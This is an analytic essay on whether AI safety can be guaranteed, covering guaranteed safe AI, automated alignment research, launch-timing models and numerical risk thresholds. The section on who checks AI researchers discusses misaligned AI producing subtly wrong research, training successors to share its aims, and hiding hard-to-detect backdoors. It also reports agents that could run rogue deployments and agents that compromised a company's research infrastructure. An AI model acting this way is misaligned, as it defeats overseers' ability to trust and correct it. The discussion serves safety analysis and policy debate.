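The most detailed plan for producing guarantees is what Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world around it. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modeled world, or a sound bound on the probability that it fails to. Other people can then check the result.

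Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. For simplicity, all the water arrives by day, and the system opens the gates only at night, when it can lower the lake by up to six metres. Three climate models give different frequencies for extreme rain, and nobody knows how likely each is to be right. The engineers therefore use the one with the most frequent extreme rain as their world model. It puts the chance that the lake rises by more than five metres on any given day at 1 in 100,000.

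The specification requires the chance of water flowing over the top in any year to stay below 1 in 100. Choosing that limit means deciding how much risk people should have to live with, and Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide this by collective deliberation.

The AI system can choose any plan for each night's release that leaves the lake at least five metres below the top by morning. If every plan meets this condition, water can flow over the top only on a day when the lake rises by more than five metres. The chance of an overflow in a year is therefore at most 365 × 1/100,000, or 0.365 percent, which is below the limit and gives the engineers their guarantee.

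This guarantee did not require understanding the AI system. A simple checking program can read each plan, reject any that leaves too little space, and open the gates fully instead. The water rises by at most five metres in the day, and the gates can lower it by six metres at night, so a safe plan is always available. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such a checker, because their guarantee covers the AI together with the hardware and software around it. This matters for frontier AI because nobody can exactly verify a neural network with billions of weights.

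But the engineers forgot about the village downstream, so the AI system can satisfy the specification by releasing six metres of water in one night and drowning everyone who lives there. A better specification would also limit the release. But if the village can survive only three metres a night, no plan can meet both requirements after a very wet day, and somebody has to decide which one to break. The world model also has a gap, because it assumes that the gates will open. If floating logs jam them, the lake will overflow even though the proof is still valid.

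### Objections to the programme

These problems become much worse for a general-purpose system. An obvious specification would forbid any action that might plausibly cause harm to a person. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to define formally, although theoretical proposals exist for both. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a range of specifications learned from data, so that safety doesn't depend on one perfect definition.

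The world model is probably the harder part. Their definition requires it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. An assistant that talks to a million people affects the world through what those people believe and do, so its world model has to include human psychology and probably politics. A superintelligence might also act through technology that nobody has invented yet.

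Where the engineers are unsure, they can build the worst case into the model, as they did with the rain. This works for rain because even the worst case is limited. But the harm a person might do after reading an AI system's answer is almost unlimited, and a verifier based on that worst case would reject nearly every useful answer. So the engineers have to use less cautious assumptions, and they then need some other reason to trust the model.

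Supporters can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to cover everything at once. Dams, power grids, medical devices and the software that confines other AI systems all have fairly narrow jobs, and guarantees for them would make the world harder to attack. The best reason to keep working on the programme, even if it takes decades, is that testing cannot rule out a system that behaves well only during tests. But premise 2 is about the general-purpose systems that companies are racing to build. Guarantees for narrow systems would make the premise false only if companies agreed to build narrow systems instead.

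The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body where Dalrymple was working when the paper appeared, set aside £59 million to develop the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI.

Some critics go further and argue that computer science rules out guarantees altogether, usually citing Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem proves that no single method can always decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, such as never sending a certain message. It is still possible to prove things about particular programs. For example, anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" once and then stops can prove that it will never send the message. Developers can also design a system to make verification easy and refuse to run any design that they can't verify, just as the checking program at the dam refuses plans. A particular frontier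 model may still be far too complicated to verify, but Rice's theorem does not show that it is.

### Do AI-written proofs change the forecast?

Experts have traditionally needed a very long time to find a proof and write it in a form that a computer can check. Two results from 2026 suggest that this work could soon be much faster. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that a team of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents mainly had to make a known result checkable by computer.

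The second result was new mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

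People don't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. They mainly have to confirm that the statement it proves is the one they meant. Less formal mathematics is easier to get wrong. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Lean would reject a proof with an error like that, although the statement of the theorem could still contain one.

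The difficult part of proving an AI system safe is stating the theorem. Mathematicians have no agreed theorem whose truth would mean that a general-purpose AI system is safe, whereas they agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says and can write it in a few lines. A faster prover would have finished Prebet, Teuber and Platzer's proof about the self-driving car sooner, but it would not have fixed the simulator's faulty brake.

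AI could also help with specifications. If proofs take minutes instead of months, engineers can try out a specification, ask for the strangest behaviour it allows, and correct it the same afternoon. At the dam, an AI system might have shown the engineers a plan that released six metres of water in one night, and somebody would probably have thought of the village. It could not have found the logs this way, because the model did not include them.

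The effect of AI mathematics on the forecast therefore depends on how much of the remaining work is proving. In the earlier example, developers could build a dangerous system in 2029, and researchers could meet the standard in 2045, after 18 years of work from the start of 2027. The table shows what would happen if AI made the proving a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged.

| Years of proving | Years of specifying and modelling | Guarantee arrives | Length of halt needed |
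|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 2039 | 10 years |
| 12 | 6 | 2033 | 4 years |
| 17 | 1 | 2028 | None |

The last row is plausible for security software, since engineers can often say fairly precisely what it should do. For a general-purpose system, the first row looks more realistic, and even 12 years may be optimistic because nobody knows how to begin the task. Fast proofs could shorten a halt by years, but they do not by themselves make premise 2 false.

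### Could AI do the alignment research?

If the difficult part is the thinking that comes before a proof, AI might do that too. One of OpenAI's reasons for automating research is that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Developers would build a system that is good at research but too weak to escape their control. They would run many copies of it on alignment, check the results, use them to align a slightly stronger system, and then use that system to help align the next one.

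The number of researchers would no longer be much of a limit. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to KSL. That is probably far more workers than the whole alignment field has ever had, though the agents are not yet as good as human researchers.

But speeding up capability and safety research equally does not change which finishes first. With two years of capability work and 18 years of safety work left, tripling the speed of both would bring the dangerous system in eight months and the guarantee in six years. A halt would need to last a little over five years instead of 16. For the guarantee to come first, AI would have to speed up safety research more than nine times as much as capability research.

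There is little sign of that so far. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research on safety. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counts work that helps safety and capability equally as capability work. At OpenAI, new security rules in August cut the computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week. OpenAI reports that training on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

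AI may also help capability research more than alignment research, because it does best when it can check whether it has succeeded. Capability researchers can usually look at a benchmark score, but alignment researchers often want to know whether a system would behave well in a situation that nobody can safely create, and no score measures that directly. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up covers only clearly defined tasks, so it may be a poor guide to alignment research.

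### Who checks the AI researchers?

MIRI's more basic objection is that people would have to trust the early systems before those systems had worked out how to make AI trustworthy. A misaligned AI researcher could produce work that looks right but is wrong, or could train its successor to share its own aims. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that no output of a powerful AI would be both strong enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first.

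Recent incidents lend this objection some support. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. None of this shows that agents have sabotaged alignment research, but the companies would be giving that research to similar agents working on similar systems.

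The usual reply is that people can check work they could not have done themselves. For example, they can accept a computer-checked proof without knowing anything about the motives of the AI that wrote it. If an AI system proposes a training method to stop models from deceiving people, researchers can test it by deliberately training a deceptive model, applying the method, and seeing whether the deception stops.

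This reply works best for proofs and less well for the rest of alignment research. An experiment on a weak model shows that the method works on that model, but the disagreement about the first critical try is over whether such results carry over to a much stronger one. Checking a finished model also has limits. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone can give a model a behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it. An AI that is sufficiently capable at research might be able to do this to its successor.

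Using more AI systems as reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how safety engineers multiply the failure rates of independent parts. If two reviewers each miss 1 flaw in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. Two copies of the same model will probably miss many of the same flaws, so the combined rate could be close to 1 in 100.

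Companies already check agents' actions on a very large scale. Anthropic, for example, screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked more than 21,000 out of more than a billion, or about one in 47,000. Such a filter can catch an agent that tries to delete a file it shouldn't touch, but it is much less likely to catch one that reaches a subtly wrong conclusion about alignment, because writing down a wrong conclusion is not a forbidden action.

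Small risks could also add up. If each generation of AI had a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody caught, the chance of at least one such flaw in 20 generations would be about 18 percent. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is least certain whether anyone could solve alignment under recursive self-improvement, because rare cases of misalignment could become more common and less well understood until people lost control.

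OpenAI is nearly as cautious about its own plan, writing that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and cannot assume safety research will keep pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down and wants mandatory safety rules.

The plan may well produce useful alignment research, and some of it may come with proofs. Most of it will probably be experimental evidence, which can provide assurance but not a guarantee. Companies would have to build AI that can do research largely by itself before they could find out how good its alignment research is. Scher and colleagues want governments to halt development before that point, because the same AI could also speed up the race to superintelligence. If governments wait to see whether automated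 alignment research works, they may lose the chance to halt development where MIRI thinks they should.

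## How much risk would justify going ahead without a guarantee?

A guarantee for general-purpose systems may take decades, if it ever comes. Until then, governments have to choose between going ahead on weaker evidence and waiting.

Under a strict rule, nobody may build a system whose chance of causing a catastrophe is above a tiny limit, however much is lost by waiting. The demand for a guarantee is a strict rule with a limit close to zero. Under a comparative rule, governments weigh the risk of going ahead now against everything they would lose by waiting and choose the smaller loss, so there is no fixed limit on the risk they may accept.

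The comparative rule fits in one line. Let *R*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, *R*₁ the risk if they go ahead after a halt, *H* the risk that the halt itself adds, and *B* the benefits lost by waiting. Waiting is better when

*R*₀ − *R*₁ > *H* + *B*

All four are shares of what is at stake. If a good future with advanced AI would last 500 years, a five-year delay loses about 1 percent of it, which is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

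Suppose, for illustration, that a halt adds 2 percentage points of risk, perhaps because some countries would cheat, and loses benefits worth another 1 point. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 3 points. Cutting it from 10 percent to 4 percent would justify the halt, but if waiting only cut it from 2 percent to 1 percent, going ahead would be better. A strict limit of 0.1 percent would rule out going ahead in either case, even after the halt, because the remaining risk of 4 percent or 1 percent would still be far above the limit.

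With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.1 percent limit on the chance of killing everyone would still allow 8.2 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who die of all causes in seven weeks. Someone who expects superintelligence to prevent most ordinary deaths could therefore think that waiting a year to remove the last 0.1 percent of risk would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

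### The cost of waiting for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped bring the danger to wide attention, works this reasoning out in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player who puts down the gun is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

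His simplest model counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a chance *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

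The 97 percent figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. Many advocates of a halt want to build superintelligence later, so Bostrom's second model is more useful. In it, 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting, while safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed fraction. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. The table shows some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

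| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are in the middle rows. If safety research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for little improvement in safety, and if it is very fast, only a short delay is needed.

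If the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launching becomes the better choice in Bostrom's model after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 percent. Waiting another year would cut the risk by about 2 points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and most of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would also cause a loss of about 2 points.

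The best time to launch depends heavily on how people value their own futures, even when the assumptions about AI safety stay the same. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch now. If people care 3 percent less about each year further off, waiting 29 years is best. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching now is best again. If people also value extra years less the more they already have, the best wait is 4.4 years.

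The model also overstates the harm of short delays. Its constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average lifespan, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people alive are still fairly young. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, using the real death rate lowers the risk at which launching becomes best from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. The correction matters less for a delay of several decades, because today's population would grow old in that time.

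In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because researchers can then study the system itself. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to move quickly until such a system exists, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Anyone worried about the first critical try will object that this pause may come too late, because a system able to take control could try to do so while researchers were studying it.

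Older people have more to gain from speed than younger people. A 90-year-old who waits ten years will probably miss the benefits, while a healthy child loses perhaps 70 years of life if an early launch fails. Bostrom notes that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents', and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But some people past middle age oppose hurrying. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

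Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He also leaves future generations out of the analysis.

### Does it matter whether AI brings wealth or longer lives?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Americans today value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk is therefore an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so another year of using AI is worth it. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent and it would not be worth starting.

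As people get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, so eventually they should stop using AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious assumption, also common in economics, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

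In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, depending on what AI brings if all goes well and how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

| Result if AI goes well | Value falls slowly | Value falls quickly | Value falls very quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
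| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the last two columns, infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, because money can make people only so much better off. Halving the death rate changes it greatly, because longer lives can make up for a risk to life in a way that more money cannot.

The case for accepting a one-in-four risk of extinction therefore depends almost entirely on the medical treatments AI would produce. If ordinary research or narrow AI tools could produce the same treatments during a halt, the acceptable risk would fall back to about 2 to 7 percent. Bostrom reasons similarly, giving the example of a treatment that slows ageing by 90 percent and arrives within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying in that time than they now face over ten years.

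Jones compares using AI now with never using it, and acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, also accounts for safety progress during a pause and growth from sources other than AI. His original calculations of the best pause contained an error, and the corrected version favours pausing in some cases. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also allows for waiting and still finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk.

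### Do future generations count?

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born. If humanity could last another million years, a 20-year delay would lose only 0.002 percent of that future. On the comparative rule, cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would easily justify the delay, as long as the halt added no risk of its own. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

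The same arithmetic makes the dangers of a halt more important. If the halt added a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, or of humanity never building safe superintelligence, the expected loss would be 50 times the loss from the delay itself. People who care mainly about the distant future should therefore worry much less about how long a halt lasts than about whether it could cause permanent harm.

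Economists often give later benefits less weight, so the distant future can count for very little. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner who discounts may prefer rapid growth even when extinction is certain to follow.

Jones found that giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because people would be risking an almost endless future. But if AI halves the death rate and the discount rate is near zero, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. Everyone in every later generation would live longer, which adds up to an enormous gain in Jones's model.

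That gain would justify a 90 percent risk only if there were no later chance to get it. If people could have the same medicine 20 years later at a tenth of the risk, later generations would lose almost nothing by the delay and would be far more likely to exist. So counting future generations usually favours waiting when safety is improving, unless the halt itself could permanently prevent that future.

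A government doesn't have to settle any of this before spending more on safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, warn that an argument based on future generations goes too far for a democracy, because it implies reducing extinction risk even if people alive now must make extreme sacrifices. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

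In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, because US agencies value a life at about $10 million. That is more than a year of US economic output per person. In most of his scenarios, it makes sense to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even with no weight on future generations. The answer depends partly on how much safety the money buys, which nobody has measured. Governments can reduce the risk by spending as well as by waiting, so one that refuses to wait has even more reason to spend.

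### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

All these models require a probability of catastrophe, and estimates for AI range from below 3 percent to above 95 percent. The precautionary principle supports a strict rule without requiring such an estimate. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a dangerous activity. People who demand a guarantee from AI developers also want the developers to bear that burden.

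One way to turn precaution into a decision rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates why this is usually a poor rule. If one option gives a payoff of 7 or 6, and another gives 15 or 5, maximin selects the first. It gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore defends maximin only under four conditions:

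1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Estimates vary enormously, which suggests that AI meets the first condition, and extinction is clearly unacceptable. Experts still disagree about whether the threat is realistic, though the fourth condition requires only that the danger be credible, not probable.

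The second condition is the hardest to satisfy. A healthy person in a rich country might not care much about living to 1,400, but someone with a fatal disease that AI could cure would care a great deal. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome, which a halt does not do if it might end in war or in a sudden race to build the most dangerous systems.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a rule of precaution can also forbid the precaution itself. If governments must act against every possible danger, and both AI and a halt might be dangerous, they can choose neither. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that experts put the risk of going ahead now anywhere from 2 to 10 percent, and that a halt would cut it to 4 percent in the worst case. A pessimist assumes 10 percent and decides to wait, because a halt removes 6 points of risk and its drawbacks amount to only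 3. But if the experts are equally unsure about the halt, and think it could add anywhere from 2 to 8 points of risk, a consistent pessimist has to assume 8. The drawbacks then amount to 9 points, more than the 6 the halt removes, so the pessimist goes ahead.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that acting and not acting are rarely equally dangerous. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined the record and found that delays in responding to early warnings often led to serious and lasting harm. Supposedly excessive precautions, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin, usually had small costs and were fairly easy to reverse.

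This is a good reason to take early warnings about AI seriously, but a weaker reason for a worldwide halt, which would mean giving up far more than a warning label does and might be hard to lift. Defenders of precaution who answer Sunstein by comparing the dangers on each side are also close to using the comparative rule. They can still give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but they have to do it on both sides.

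Philosophers also disagree about whether precaution can work as a decision rule. Martin Peterson tried to prove that every serious version contradicts reasonable conditions for rational choice. Critics answered that his proof assumes people can list all the outcomes and judge their relative likelihoods, which they can't do under deep uncertainty. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the proof to deep uncertainty. Hopster still defends a precautionary rule for decisions where cost-benefit analysis gives no answer, using climate change as his example.

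*There is no core to precaution* differs from both in arguing that no single rule or formula can capture what careful people do. They might slow down, keep a reserve or look for more information, none of which requires assuming the worst.

### Keeping the choice open

Nobody can undo extinction, but a government that halts AI development can usually reverse that decision later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people are unsure about the outcomes, expect to learn more and face a choice they may be unable to reverse, they should give some extra weight to the reversible option. A country that leaves a rainforest standing can still cut it down next year, but cutting it down now rules out almost every other use of it.

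Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so its average risk is 10 percent. A year of study would show which kind it was but would not make it safer. Developers could then release a harmless system or hold back a dangerous one for repair. Comparing only the system's average risk now and in a year leaves out this choice and shows no improvement, so going ahead looks better.

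If the year of waiting loses 3 points, as in the earlier examples, and a full repair loses another 4, the expected loss from waiting is 5 points, because there is a 50 percent chance that no repair is needed. That is less than the 10 percent risk that waiting removes, so waiting is clearly better.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a model with safety tests. Developers don't know the true risk, and they run a new test each time their safety work has cut it by another 20 percent. A system with a 30 percent risk has a 30 percent chance of failing a test. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This does better than any pause of fixed length, which is a good argument for lifting a halt based on evidence rather than on a preset date.

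The policy works only if the tests are informative and developers are willing to act on the results. A dangerous system that behaved well only during tests could pass every time, and a developer following the policy would then launch it early.

Waiting also has irreversible effects, since anyone who dies during a halt cannot benefit from a later cure. But humanity could still build the system after a halt, whereas nobody could choose anything after extinction. Whether keeping that choice open outweighs the deaths depends on how much people expect to learn by waiting. If researchers would know no more in 2040 than they do today, keeping it open until then would be worth very little.

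### Who may take the risk?

Bostrom's heart patient chooses the operation himself, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they want superintelligence. On one view, that lack of consent is reason enough not to proceed, because nobody may impose even a small risk of extinction on people who have not agreed to it. A surgeon who operated without asking would wrong the patient even if the odds were good and the operation succeeded.

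The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticises ordinary cost-benefit analysis for adding up gains and losses regardless of who bears them or whether anyone accepted the risk willingly. Bostrom's simplest model does the same. He notes that its risk figure can also stand for the share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 percent of humanity would therefore pass, because the other 3 percent would live long enough to raise average life expectancy. Most people would call that mass murder. Bostrom presents the model as a calculation of life expectancy, which cannot by itself show what anyone has a right to do.

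Taken literally, though, the argument from consent would forbid ordinary activities such as driving, which imposes a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it. A common answer is that pedestrians also benefit from roads, can vote for lower speed limits and can claim compensation if a car hits them. The benefits of superintelligence might also reach everyone, and people could vote on whether to build it. But no one could avoid the risk of extinction by moving elsewhere, or be compensated if it happened.

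A halt also affects people who did not agree to it. Someone with a cancer that AI could cure in five years might reasonably ask who gave governments permission to delay the cure. One reply is that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to help them, so causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In a related argument about climate change, Simon Caney says people must avoid plausible threats to human rights whatever their probability. But his argument depends on there being an alternative that violates nobody's rights. Whether a halt qualifies depends on whether the patient has a right to a cure that nobody has invented yet.

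Eight billion people will never all agree, and many of those affected are children or not yet born. Requiring unanimous consent would forbid superintelligence forever, even with a guarantee, because a proof about the physical world always leaves some chance of error. Advocates who want to avoid that result need a substitute for unanimity, most obviously a democratic decision. The *Statement on Superintelligence* already includes something like this in its demand for strong public buy-in.

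Once a vote can stand in for consent, the argument no longer requires the risk to be zero. Voters could accept a 1 percent chance of extinction in return for a cure for cancer, which a strict limit of 0.1 percent would forbid. They could also reject a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

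## Could a numerical risk limit replace the guarantee?

Once a society has decided how much risk it will accept, a regulator can set that figure as a limit and hold every developer to it. Aviation and nuclear regulators already do this, and they have never required proof that an accident is impossible.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how such limits, known as risk thresholds, could work for AI. For example, a company might be allowed to release a model only if doing so adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon in the next 12 months. The period matters, because a group that needed three years to build the weapon would fall outside this limit. The range of harms that each limit covers also matters. The US once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from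 a rocket launch, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If it had instead divided the same danger into ten parts and kept the limit for each at 30 in a million, the total permitted risk would have been 300 in a million.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require extra safety measures once a model can do a specified thing, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Testers can measure capabilities much more easily than risk, but the same capability may be nearly harmless or very dangerous, depending on who can use the model and how well society has prepared.

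Koessler and colleagues would use both a risk limit and capability thresholds. A company or regulator would choose an acceptable level of risk, work out how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk exceeds that level. They want the risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them, because the estimates are still unreliable. Going over the risk limit might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not automatically stop a release.

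Later proposals fill in parts of this plan. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests grading severity in bands, such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues describe recent work that ties capability thresholds to numerical levels of risk and to specific accident scenarios. But they find that AI developers still mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Levy and Perl's statistical method relies on a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate, and they write that no major jurisdiction has set one.

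A numerical risk limit has to specify a probability as well as an amount of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company no credit for a numerical risk tolerance, although the company's framework mentions thousands of deaths or injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework gives no probability for any specific risk, so nobody can tell how likely such a disaster would have to be before the company would hold a model back.

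### Limits for reactors, airliners and AI

The table compares limits in two established industries with two proposals for AI. Koessler and colleagues report the British nuclear limit and the airliner limit, which comes from 1988 American guidance. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure for American reactors.

| Activity | Event | Highest acceptable probability |
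|---|---|---|
| Flying a US airliner | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Running a UK nuclear plant | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Running a US nuclear reactor | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Building advanced AI (Russell) | Loss of control | 1 in 100 million per year |
| Building advanced AI (Greenblatt) | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 400 over a company's lifetime |

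These limits still allow accidents. If 400 reactors all ran exactly at the American limit, core damage would occur at one of them about every 25 years. People can accept that partly because core damage does not necessarily kill anyone. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island melted part of a core, but the containment building held.

British regulators also have a lower figure, one in a million per year, below which they consider the risk broadly acceptable. Between the two figures, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator at one in 50,000 therefore can't stop just because it is under the upper limit.

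Many regulators set stricter limits on accidents that could kill more people. The Dutch nuclear rule limits the probability of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000 per year. The limit is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths, so each tenfold rise in deaths makes it a hundred times stricter. Extended to the 8.2 billion people now alive, the same formula would allow a yearly risk of about one in 67 billion trillion. The rule was not designed for extinction, and no evidence could show that a technology met that limit.

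Risk limits from other industries offer little guidance for AI. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. Maritime regulators did try to weigh risks against benefits, following aviation's example and measuring benefits by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery can help millions of people who never pay the company that made it.

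Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who signed the 2025 statement, has asked companies to prove that they can keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He compares this with the requirements for nuclear reactors, though it is ten thousand times stricter than the American limit for core damage. The extra strictness makes sense if losing control could kill everyone.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests limiting the total existential risk that one company imposes over its lifetime to 0.25 percent, though he doubts companies would stop if they could not meet that limit. He bases the figure partly on a comparison with ordinary mortality, which is about 0.7 percent per year, and he has some sympathy for a limit of 1 percent. For a company that lasted 25 years, 0.25 percent would be about 1 in 10,000 per year, ten thousand times looser than Russell's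 limit. Greenblatt would prefer a single limit for the whole industry, because ten companies that each reached 0.25 percent would together impose a risk of nearly 2.5 percent.

### Tegmark's call for a calculation

Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. His own estimate of that probability is 90 percent. PC Gamer reports that he would like several companies to agree on a standard method, which he thinks would create political pressure to act on the results.

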